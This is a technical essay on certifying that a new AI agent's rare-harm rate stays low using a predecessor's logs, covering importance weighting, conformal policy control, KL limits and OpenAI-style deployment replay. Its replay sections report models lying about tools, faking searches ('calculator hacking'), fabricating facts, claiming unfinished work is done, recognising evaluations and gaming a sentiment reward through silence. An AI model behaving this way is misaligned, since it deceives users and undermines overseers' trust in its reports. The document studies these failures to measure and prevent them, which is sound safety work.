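*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) observes that the weight of a whole response usually shrinks as the response gets longer, because most of its tokens are less probable under the new model than under the old one. The paper treats this as an advantage in training, since it encourages concise reasoning. In a harm estimate, it would give the long runs in a typical log too little weight, as happened with the sepsis patients who stayed longest.

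### The same model on different software

The earlier comparison of text-generation and training software showed that even two copies of one model can give different results. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs add numbers in different orders and with different precision.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that represents several kinds of media as tokens, compares the probabilities that the generating software and the training software gave to the same tokens. Within a response, these typically differed by about 0.001, but a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generating software and only 0.01 in the training software. One such token changes the weight of the whole run by a factor of 40.

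Researchers disagree about how stable the mismatch is. Li and colleagues treat the numerical part as roughly constant during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead finds that it depends on the model's current parameters and that smaller updates reduce it. If that is right, a developer can't measure the mismatch on the predecessor and assume it will be the same for the candidate.

A certificate should use the probabilities the candidate produces when run on the software that will serve it to users. A certificate computed with the training software applies to a slightly different agent, and the two agents can differ greatly in the rare cases that matter.

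### Why the training fixes don't give a guarantee

Developers rarely train with the full ratio. According to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the standard practice is to correct each token by its own ratio. This avoids the long product but doesn't correct for the preceding text.

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the error this causes in a training update. The bound is proportional to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute values of the log-ratios in the response. If each ratio differs from 1 by 1%, D is about 10 after 1,000 tokens and e^D is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

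Their remedy is to accept each token at random, with a probability proportional to its ratio. They treat accepted tokens as if the new model had written them, but this too leaves the preceding text uncorrected.

The same test would be valid for a certificate if it were applied to whole runs. If no weight can exceed W_max, the developer keeps each logged run with probability W/W_max, where W is the run's weight. The kept runs are then a random sample of the candidate's behaviour. About n/W_max of the n logged runs remain, so if none of them is harmful, the rule of three gives a bound of about 3·W_max/n, the same as before. The method therefore still needs a maximum weight.

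Other training methods cap the ratio for the whole response. Mao and colleagues' formula implies that a fixed limit of 1.667 in either direction would affect about 60% of 1,000-token responses and 87% of 10,000-token responses. They propose a limit that grows with response length and reaches about 20 at 10,000 tokens. With this limit, an 8-billion-parameter model's final average on mathematics tests was two to three percentage points higher than with three other methods.

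A limit of 20 would be useless for a certificate at that length. With log-normal weights and the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, it would remove about 58% of the total weight. The developer would have to count all of the removed weight as harm, so even a log that showed no harm couldn't give a bound below about 58%.

A third approach takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and Fu, 2025) reports that VeRL, a reinforcement learning library, has adopted a version of this. With this approach, a 10,000-token response whose original weight was 20 gets a weight of 20^(1/10,000), or about 1.0003. When all the weights are this close to 1, the estimate is almost the same as the predecessor's own harm rate.

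Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles without the correction. Leaving it out had little effect on stability as long as they still blocked updates that would move the model too far. Removing that block made training unstable. They describe their claim as "empirical rather than statistical" and acknowledge that leaving out the correction biases the updates. A harm estimate without the correction would be the predecessor's rate of harm.

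Training can tolerate such biases because an update only has to move the model in roughly the right direction, although *Beyond Precision* warns that capping or discarding extreme samples can make long training runs collapse. After an update, the model writes new responses, and the developer can check whether its scores are improving. A developer who relies on a certificate gets no such feedback before release.

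### What the trials could have certified

Both studies estimated task scores and did not try to certify a harm rate. Their logs were also too small to show that a harm is rare. If the candidate had been identical to the predecessor, every weight would have been 1. Even then, 2,000 harmless Wordle games would have given an upper bound of 0.15% on the harm rate, which is 15 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The largest log in Liu and colleagues' study, with 744 runs, would have given a bound of 0.4%, which is 40 times the limit.

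A larger log from the same predecessor might not be enough either. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that such a log may still lack actions that only the candidate takes.

The results do support the more modest use of screening candidates before live tests. The Wordle log was enough to predict correctly that the degraded player would score below the logged one, so a developer could have rejected the degraded player without running it. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest ranking candidates offline, then spending a small budget for live runs on the best ones or those hardest to tell apart.

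To test certification properly, researchers would need a harm common enough to count in live runs, perhaps 1 in 1,000, and a log of several hundred thousand runs with the exact probabilities saved. They would use the log to compute an upper bound on the candidate's rate of harm, then run the candidate in a sandbox to measure the actual rate. Repeating this for many candidates would show how often the bound was too low.

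## Can the change between agents be limited so that the old logs suffice?

A million clean runs can certify a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 if no run's weight can exceed 33. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee any such maximum, but a developer can build a successor that does.

### Reusing the predecessor's own responses

The simplest way is to keep the old model and change how the agent uses its responses. Suppose the new agent draws n responses from the predecessor, scores them and acts on the one with the highest score. It can act on a particular response only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the predecessor's probability of giving that response. The weight of a response is therefore at most n, whatever the scoring rule. In the disk example, the predecessor deletes backups 5% of the time. With four draws, even if deletion always got the highest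 score, the new agent would delete backups only 1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5% of the time, just under the limit of 4 × 5% = 20%.

A filter gives a similar bound. Suppose it rejects a share p of the predecessor's responses, and the agent draws again until one passes. The responses that pass keep their relative frequencies, but their probabilities must add up to 1, so each rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If the filter rejects 10% of responses, the largest weight is about 1.11.

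Neither bound requires token probabilities, so the developer avoids the problems with recorded probabilities and tokenisers. The new agent only has to sample its responses with the same settings as the old one.

A developer can also plan ahead by making the predecessor explore at random, which limits the ratio at each decision. Suppose the predecessor in the disk example picks one of the three actions at random 10% of the time. Each action then has a probability of at least 1/30, so no ratio can exceed 30. But the exploring agent will sometimes delete backups for no reason.

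All these limits apply to one decision, and they multiply over a run:

| Construction | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two responses | 2 | 32 | 1 million | 10^60 |
| Filter rejecting 1%, then redrawing | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter rejecting 10%, then redrawing | 1.1 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 1.4 billion |
| Random exploration, smallest probability 1/30 | 30 | 24 million | 10^29 | 10^295 |

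With a limit of 33, choosing the better of two responses is acceptable for up to five decisions. A filter can run for 200 steps if it rejects at most about 1.7% of responses at each step. This maximum has to hold after every possible history, because a filter that rejects 1% of responses overall might reject 90% of them when the disk is full, which gives a ratio of 10 for that step alone.

Limiting the number of redraws limits the weight. If the agent may redraw only once in the whole run, and the software ends the run at the next rejection, the weight is at most 1 plus the sum of the rejection shares at each step. So it can't exceed 31 in a run of 30 steps, even with a very strict filter.

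Exploration can also apply to whole runs. If a developer lets the candidate handle a random 3% of the predecessor's traffic, no run can have a weight above 1/0.03, or about 33. But a log of a million runs then includes 30,000 by the candidate, as many as in a live test.

### Stopping instead of redrawing

A filter that ends the run when it rejects an action avoids the multiplication. Stopping doesn't raise the probability of the responses that pass, as redrawing does. Each run of the new agent is a run of the predecessor, possibly cut short, so if the predecessor's harm rate is at most 3 in 1,000,000, the new agent's is too, for runs of any length.

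This argument holds only if stopping a run is harmless, which may not be true halfway through moving a database, and if the predecessor never undid an earlier harm later in a run, for example by restoring deleted backups. If users restart stopped tasks until a run finishes, and the filter stops a share q of runs, the harm rate per finished task can rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − q).

The same idea works for a candidate with a new model. The developer runs the predecessor beside it. Before each action, the software multiplies the ratios for all the candidate's actions so far and the one it proposes. If the product exceeds 33, the software stops the run or asks a person to take over. Any sequence of actions the candidate carries out is then at most 33 times as likely as under the predecessor. This includes sequences that end in a harmful act, so the candidate's harm rate is at most 33 times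 the predecessor's, however long the run.

The drawback is the number of interrupted runs. In the earlier example of 200 steps with roughly log-normal weights, about 6% of the candidate's runs would be interrupted if the second moment were 1.01 per step, and nearly 80% if it were 1.05. Harmless differences in wording also use up the allowance. If the candidate is nine times as likely as its predecessor to begin its reasoning with "The disk is full", two such openings give a product of 81.

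### Conformal policy control

A developer who can tolerate some harm may prefer to use data to set how far the new agent can depart from the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a way to do this. "Conformal" methods are statistical procedures that use past data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

The method begins by capping the ratio of the candidate's probability to the predecessor's at a number β:

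π_β(a | x) = min(π_new(a | x), β · π_old(a | x)) / ψ

Here x is the situation and ψ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. In the disk example with β = 2, the cap lowers the candidate's probability of deleting backups from 0.25 to 0.10. The three probabilities then add up to 0.85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives about 0.71 for asking the user, 0.18 for clearing the cache and 0.12 for deleting backups. This rescaling also raises the largest weight from 2 to 2/0.85 ≈ 2.35.

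The next step is to estimate the harm rate of this restricted agent from the old log. The estimate is a self-normalised average with one imaginary run added. That run is harmful and has the largest possible weight, w_max:

estimate = (W_1·Y_1 + … + W_n·Y_n + w_max) / (W_1 + … + W_n + w_max)

The search starts with the smallest β, at which the restricted agent is identical to the predecessor, and moves upward until the estimate exceeds the chosen tolerance. These are the results for the 1,000 logged runs in the disk example:

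| β | Chance of deleting backups | True harm rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (predecessor) | 5.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| 5 (candidate) | 25.0% | 10.6% | 11.0% |

With a tolerance of 6%, a fine enough search stops at β ≈ 2.17. The restricted agent then deletes backups about 13% of the time, and its true harm rate is about 5.8%.

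In use, the software draws an action from the candidate and accepts it with probability β · π_old/π_new, or always if that value is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. It accepts a proposed deletion about 43% of the time. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw from the predecessor and accept in proportion to the ratio. Either way, the developer has to keep the old model running.

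### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1,

average harm rate ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

where α is the tolerance. The term ε measures stability. It is the average proportional change in the chosen β when one run in the data is replaced by another.

The theorem assumes that the predecessor's harm rate is at most α, that the old and new agents can produce the same actions, and that the weights are exact. It also assumes that the search always finds an acceptable β. The mix of tasks must stay the same.

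In the experiments, the researchers approximated the weights and estimated w_max as the largest weight among fresh samples from the candidate. This estimate can be too low when harm is rare.

The stability term matters little when the tolerance is loose. With α = 20% and ε = 1%, the guaranteed upper bound on the harm rate is 20.8%. With α = 1 in 10,000 and the same ε, the bound is just over 1%, about a hundred times the tolerance. A single harmful run can have a large effect on β. Replacing one harmless run in a clean log with a harmful run of maximum weight halves the largest acceptable weight. The average change stays small only if such replacements are rare.

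The guarantee is also weaker than a certificate because it only limits the average harm rate over all the logs the developer might have collected. If the method chose a harmless agent for 99 logs out of 100 and an agent with a harm rate of 1% for the other, the average would be 1 in 10,000, even though one log in 100 led to a dangerous release. Limiting the average to 1 in 200,000 would give a 95% certificate for a limit of 1 in 10,000, because the harm rate could then exceed that limit for at most 5% of logs.

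All the reported tests of policy control used much looser tolerances:

- In one experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, about robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. The tolerance for breaking an artificial constraint was 20%, and the method kept to it. In some cases the restricted program even learned more accurately than the unrestricted one.
- A search for the highest point of a mathematical function had a tolerance of 40%, and violations stayed well below it.
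- A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a simplified imitation of molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the search, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

These tolerances are between 2,000 and more than 6,000 times looser than 1 in 10,000. For a clean log, the imaginary harmful run makes the estimate about w_max/n, so meeting a tolerance of α takes about w_max/α runs. With a maximum weight of 10, a tolerance of 20% takes about 40 runs and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 takes about 100,000, before allowing for the stability term. A certificate requires an average of 1 in 200,000, which would take about 2 million runs. The direct bound of 3·W_max/n needs only 300,000, so a developer with a clean log and a known maximum weight should use that instead.

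Long runs also remain a problem. The software can reject a proposed action and draw another, but it can't reject a whole run after the agent has changed files. It therefore has to apply the cap at each step, and the weights still multiply across steps.

### Choosing the candidate that looks safest

Conformal policy control also deals with a bias that arises when a developer estimates the harm rates of many candidates and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the lowest one is probably low partly by chance. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

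Suppose 20 candidates all have a harm rate of 3 in 10,000, and the log provides as much information about each as 10,000 live runs would. Each candidate then has about a 5% chance of showing no harm. If the estimates were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one candidate showed no harm, and with 100 candidates the chance would be over 99%. Estimates from the same log tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

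The same bias can arise without an obvious choice between candidates. The search-engine algorithm of Jagerman and colleagues uses each logged search to improve the new policy, then uses the same log to calculate the policy's confidence bounds. The policy has therefore already adapted to chance features of the data used to test it.

Many conformal methods assess one policy that the developer fixed in advance, so they don't solve this problem. For example, *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) reweights old data to give an interval that should contain a new policy's total score in a given proportion of runs. If the developer computes such intervals for many policies and then picks one, the stated proportion may not hold for the policy chosen.

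Prinster and colleagues instead prove their theorem for whichever β the search selects. The search tries candidates in order from cautious to bold and stops at the first failure, so it can't skip over several bad results to reach a bold candidate that looks safe by luck. The theorem covers only the choice of β, so a developer who also wants to choose between five separately trained models needs other data for that choice. The runs used to calibrate β must also be separate from the training data.

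Building a maximum weight into the agent is a simpler way to avoid the problem. The bound 3·W_max/n depends on the log only through the predecessor's harm rate. If that rate is below 3/n, the bound is correct for every agent with the same maximum weight, including one trained on the log. The developer can then compare any number of candidates at 95% confidence, without the stricter 99% level that separate tests of five candidates would need.

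### Is a small KL divergence enough?

Developers already limit how far training moves a language model, usually by penalising the KL divergence from an earlier version. But KL divergence is an average of log-weights, so it can stay small while rare runs have very large weights. In the published-password example, the candidate publishes a password 10,000 times as often as its predecessor, but the KL divergence is only about 0.008 nats.

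We can calculate the worst case exactly. If the predecessor's harm rate is q and the candidate's is h, the KL divergence over whole runs must be at least

h · ln(h/q) + (1 − h) · ln((1 − h)/(1 − q))

The table shows the highest harm rate that each KL limit allows when q is 3 in 1,000,000.

| KL divergence over the whole run | Highest possible harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 nats | 0.01% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.18% |
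| 0.1 nats | 1.3% |
| 1 nat | 10.5% |
| 10 nats | 82% |

The two agents in the 200-step example with a second moment of 1.01 per step have a KL divergence of about 1 nat. A KL limit loose enough to allow that divergence would also permit a harm rate a thousand times the target. Limiting each run's weight to 33 allows a KL divergence of up to ln 33, or 3.5 nats, but still supports a certificate because it rules out the rare runs with extreme weights.

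*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection. Developers usually measure the divergence from a model that imitates human writing. Suppose people would never do a certain thing, but the imitation gives it a small probability because it hasn't seen enough evidence to rule it out. A new model that matches the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the people, because it can do something they never would.

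The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and assigns more credence to shorter ones. Any program that predicts human behaviour can be altered to start maximising reward when some simple event happens for the first time. Until that event, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can be used to tell them apart. If the alteration adds 20 bits, the imitator assigns the altered program at least 2^−20 of the original's credence. A new agent can therefore switch to maximising reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of roughly 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues afterwards. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

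Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent's total KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing; the student then tended to say nothing too, and silence received a neutral score of 0.5. Much of the permitted divergence came from the agent's first few replies, after which staying silent added very little.

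The researchers conclude that developers should look at the total divergence, not the average per token. Ten nats over 256 tokens averages only about 0.04 nats per token. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total allowance, silence was about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20. A language model judge preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat agent in about 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent in about 89%.

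These results have limits. The paper acknowledges that no real model is the theorem's ideal imitator, and the experiment didn't test the claim that strategies with very high rewards are simple. The first objection also has less force for certification, because the log measures the predecessor's own behaviour, whether or not it resembles people's. The second still applies, because a predecessor may give a small probability to strange behaviour in situations that the log doesn't contain, and a candidate can make that behaviour common with only a modest KL divergence from the predecessor.

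KL divergence does have advantages over total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two agents give to any set of outcomes. If the predecessor could never do something, a candidate with a finite KL divergence from it can't do it either. A limit on total variation distance doesn't guarantee this. The paper proves that an agent maximising reward under such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, which is what a developer fears when the reward is flawed.

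Cohen and colleagues' remedy resembles a filter that stops the run. Their cautious imitator considers several plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, it never overestimates how likely a human would be to take an action, so an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the human. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model.

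### Believing that the new version is better

Engineers who replace safety software often have no probabilities to compare, only experience with the old system and reasons to think the new one is an improvement. Regulators accept such arguments. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and American rules allow some medical devices to be sold because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device.

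Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what such a belief can justify. An assessor states only two things: a confidence c that the new system is no worse than the old one, and a confidence 1 − d that the old system's failure probability is at most p. The method then considers every set of beliefs consistent with these statements and reports the worst result. Before any tests of the new system, the worst-case average failure probability is

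1 − (c − d) × (1 − p)

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the new system is no worse and 99% sure that the old one fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The worst case is still 11%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out an 11% chance that the new system always fails. A few successful tests quickly make that possibility implausible:

| Successful tests of the new system | Worst-case average failure probability |
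|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

A new system that is "no worse" than the old one could be exactly as bad, so the result can't fall below the old system's bound of 0.1% unless the assessor gives the old system some chance of being perfect. If that chance is 50%, 10,000 successful tests lower the worst case to 0.0037%. That belief may be reasonable for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but it is hard to justify for a language model that gives some probability to almost any text.

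The same reasoning applies to the coding agent and its successor. Suppose the developer is 95% confident, based on the log, that the predecessor's harm rate is at most 3 in 1,000,000. The table shows how many live runs the successor must then complete without causing harm before the developer can be 95% sure, in the worst case, that its harm rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

| Prior confidence that the successor is no worse | Harmless live runs needed |
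|---|---|
| 95% | 7,700 |
| 90% | 12,500 |
| 67% | 25,500 |
| 50% | 32,400 |

An ordinary live test takes 30,000 runs and requires no prior belief. A developer who is 90% confident can therefore skip more than half of those runs, but one who is only 50% confident can't skip any.

The number is hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% may be a cautious figure for a bug fix, since programmers usually succeed in improving a program, but they know of no real case where anyone has stated this confidence as a number. For language models, a developer could look at the record of past replacements. Williams and colleagues report rates of hateful and self-harm content for four GPT models, and the rate fell in four of the six comparisons between successive models. A record like that supports a confidence closer to 67% than 90%, and six comparisons are very few.

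Littlewood and colleagues show that applying what we know about the old system unchanged to the new one is too optimistic, even for an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, reusing the old system's distribution gives an average of about 9 failures per million uses after 100,000 successful tests, but the worst-case average is 26. Reusing it means assuming that the new system is as likely to be excellent as the old one was to begin with. In the worst case, the new system is excellent only if the old one was, and otherwise it is just good enough to pass most of the tests.

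These calculations also assume that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative approach to tests that may be correlated, such as many runs on the same repository.

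## What is gained by generating fresh responses from the new agent?

Even a developer who is 90% confident in the new agent needs about 12,500 live runs of it. Replay can supply similar evidence without a live system. The new agent is given an opening from the predecessor's logs and writes the next response. Nobody carries out that response, so a proposed deletion does no damage.

### Which part of the weight disappears

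Let x be an opening, meaning everything in a logged run up to the point where the agent has to act. In real use, the candidate would reach x and give response a with probability

P_new(x) × π_new(a | x)

In replay, the opening comes from the predecessor's log but the response comes from the candidate, so the probability is

P_old(x) × π_new(a | x)

Dividing the first by the second cancels π_new(a | x) and leaves

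W(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The fresh response therefore needs no ratio. If x ends just before action t, W(x) is the product of the two agents' probability ratios for actions 1 to t − 1, because the environment's factors cancel as before. The first response to a user's request has no earlier actions, so W(x) is 1 and replay is as informative as a live test on the same requests.

The support condition no longer applies to the response either. In the published-password example, a log of a million runs usually contains no harmful run, but if the candidate publishes the password in its first response, 30,000 replays would contain about 30 cases of this. The developer also doesn't need the predecessor's token probabilities, and the candidate can have a different tokeniser.

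Later openings still reflect the predecessor's behaviour. Suppose the developer replays only the testing decision in the earlier example, where skipping the tests causes harm only if the backups are gone. The predecessor deleted the backups a fifth as often as the candidate would, so the estimated harm rate is 2.5% instead of 12.5%. Weighting the openings would correct this but would also bring back the variance that grows with every step.

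The developer can instead start from an early opening and let the candidate continue for many turns. The candidate's actions then need no ratios, but something has to supply the environment's replies. If p is the real environment's probability of a reply and q is the simulator's, the weight of a simulated run is

[p(o_2 | h_1, a_1) / q(o_2 | h_1, a_1)] × … × [p(o_T | h_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) / q(o_T | h_{T−1}, a_{T−1})]

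Weighting a log cancels the environment's factors and leaves the agents' factors, whereas simulation cancels the agents' factors and leaves the environment's. Simulation is worse in one respect, because nobody can compute p, the real environment's probability for each reply, and so nobody can correct for the simulator's errors. If the simulator's probability for any set of replies is wrong by at most ε at each step, the harm rate over T steps can be wrong by up to about T × ε. To guarantee an error below 1 in 10,000 over 200 steps, ε must be below 1 in 2 million.

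### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues call their version of replay "deployment simulation". They picked user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to and including that message, and had the new model write the next response. The 1.3 million conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

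They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming unfinished work was complete.

The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Both sets were blinded, because nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April. Those rates came from a two-week period that began a week after the release.

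The table shows some of the results, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

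The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, even though the rate had tripled, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as predicted, and sampling error can't explain the miss. The predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases in 200,000 responses. The 95% upper bound for that count is about 3.9 per 100,000, and the real rate was nine times that bound.

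Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", collections of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the prompt collections in 7. Three of the collections' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the scores couldn't change. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts, and replay got all four right. With small changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the collections in 16.

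Replay did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's old rates would stay the same. The team scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases later observed. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

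Replay gave better rate estimates than the prompt collections in 6 of 9 categories. The count was 8 of 9 before the researchers fixed a mistake in how they calculated the prompt-collection estimates. They had already seen the results when they made the fix, so they say this comparison should not count as confirmatory.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the GPT-5 releases. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but copying the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation, because GPT-5.2's rates ranged from about 1 to 268 per 100,000.

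The team also tested whether replay could reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of replayed responses would have found it before that release. This is only one example, though, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI says the lowest rate the method can detect is about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

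A replay forecast can fail because the old openings differ from the new ones, or because the test environment differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own post-release conversations. Any difference between those responses and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the test environment or from chance. Comparing GPT-5.4's responses to its own openings with its responses to GPT-5.2's openings measures the effect of using the older openings.

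The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that sampled responses differently from the live service. They have since fixed that software.

This is encouraging for replay, because a developer can improve its test software but can't know what openings a new model will be given. But the result concerns a single response in a chat, after a modest change of model. Users write much of a chat's opening, whereas an agent's task may open almost entirely with the agent's actions and their results. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in models' capabilities. They also suggest using the most recent conversations, since rates often drifted while a model was in service.

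Replay largely avoided the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as evaluations, nearly the same share as for real ones. Explicit reasoning about being evaluated appeared in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones. Both shares are tiny, but a rare harm could depend on such cases.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat response is mostly text, so the developer can label it as soon as the candidate has written it. But an agent requests a file and decides what to do based on its contents, which depend on the state of a computer that has usually changed since the original run. One run may involve hundreds of these requests, and it is often impossible to rebuild every repository, server and account.

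Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' replies. They tested this on the roughly 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's employees. The logged agent used GPT-5.4 and the candidate was GPT-5.5. The simulator had four kinds of help:

- It could see the original run, so it could return the recorded reply to an identical command and imitate failures such as a lost connection.
- It had a copy of the code from the time of the original run, in an isolated container where it could really execute commands.
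- It could search a database of tool calls and replies from other runs.
- It had read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the shared opening with one real and one simulated continuation, and asked it to judge which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator's instructions and the judge's.

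OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex openings. The rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, with differences that OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". The replay predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

A judge's failure to tell simulated runs from real ones is weak evidence about rare harms. Suppose the simulator is perfect except in 1 run in 1,000, where the real environment would have led the candidate to do damage and the simulated one doesn't. Even an ideal judge could improve on guessing by only about 0.1 percentage points. The estimated harm rate would still be wrong by up to 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

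The original run also becomes less useful as the candidate departs from it. If the candidate opens a backup server that the predecessor never opened, the log contains no reply from that server, and the simulator has to invent one. Invented replies can make an estimate badly wrong. For example, the learned simulator of Liu and colleagues predicted a 78% success rate for an agent that always failed.

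### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use a company's private logs, so the OpenAI team repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models respond to 100,000 of the WildChat openings. The average error was 2.44-fold, versus 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

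In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study of five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to the real rate, although the model that wrote the original conversations did not have this habit. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

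Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the average error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

### What a clean replay certifies

Suppose the coding agent's successor responds to 30,000 openings, each from a separate logged run, and the graders flag none. By the rule of three, its harm rate on openings of that kind is at most 1 in 10,000 per response, with 95% confidence. This certificate is valid only for that mix of openings, test environment and labelling procedure.

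A limit on harm per run is much harder to meet than a limit per response. The chance of harm in a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If a run has 200 steps, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per run allows an average of 1 in 2 million per response, so the developer needs 6 million clean responses. Live testing would need 30,000 runs, which contain the same amount of text because each run has 200 responses. The calculation assumes that the successor meets the same situations as the predecessor. If no opening's weight can exceed W_max, the developer can remove that assumption by multiplying the bound by W_max.

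The developer could use past forecasts to allow for errors in the test environment. The largest of the 20 errors for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. If the error for a new category were equally likely to hold any rank among those 20, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of being the largest. Multiplying a forecast by 21 would therefore cover the error about 95% of the time. To certify a rate of 1 in 10,000 per response, the developer would need to show a replayed rate below 1 in 210,000, which would take about 630,000 clean responses. The overall confidence would be about 90%.

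That reasoning is only rough, because errors in the same release share causes and so are more likely to be large together. The 20 categories were also common enough to measure, and a rare failure that depends on an unusual server state may behave quite differently. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

### Choosing a source that misbehaves more often

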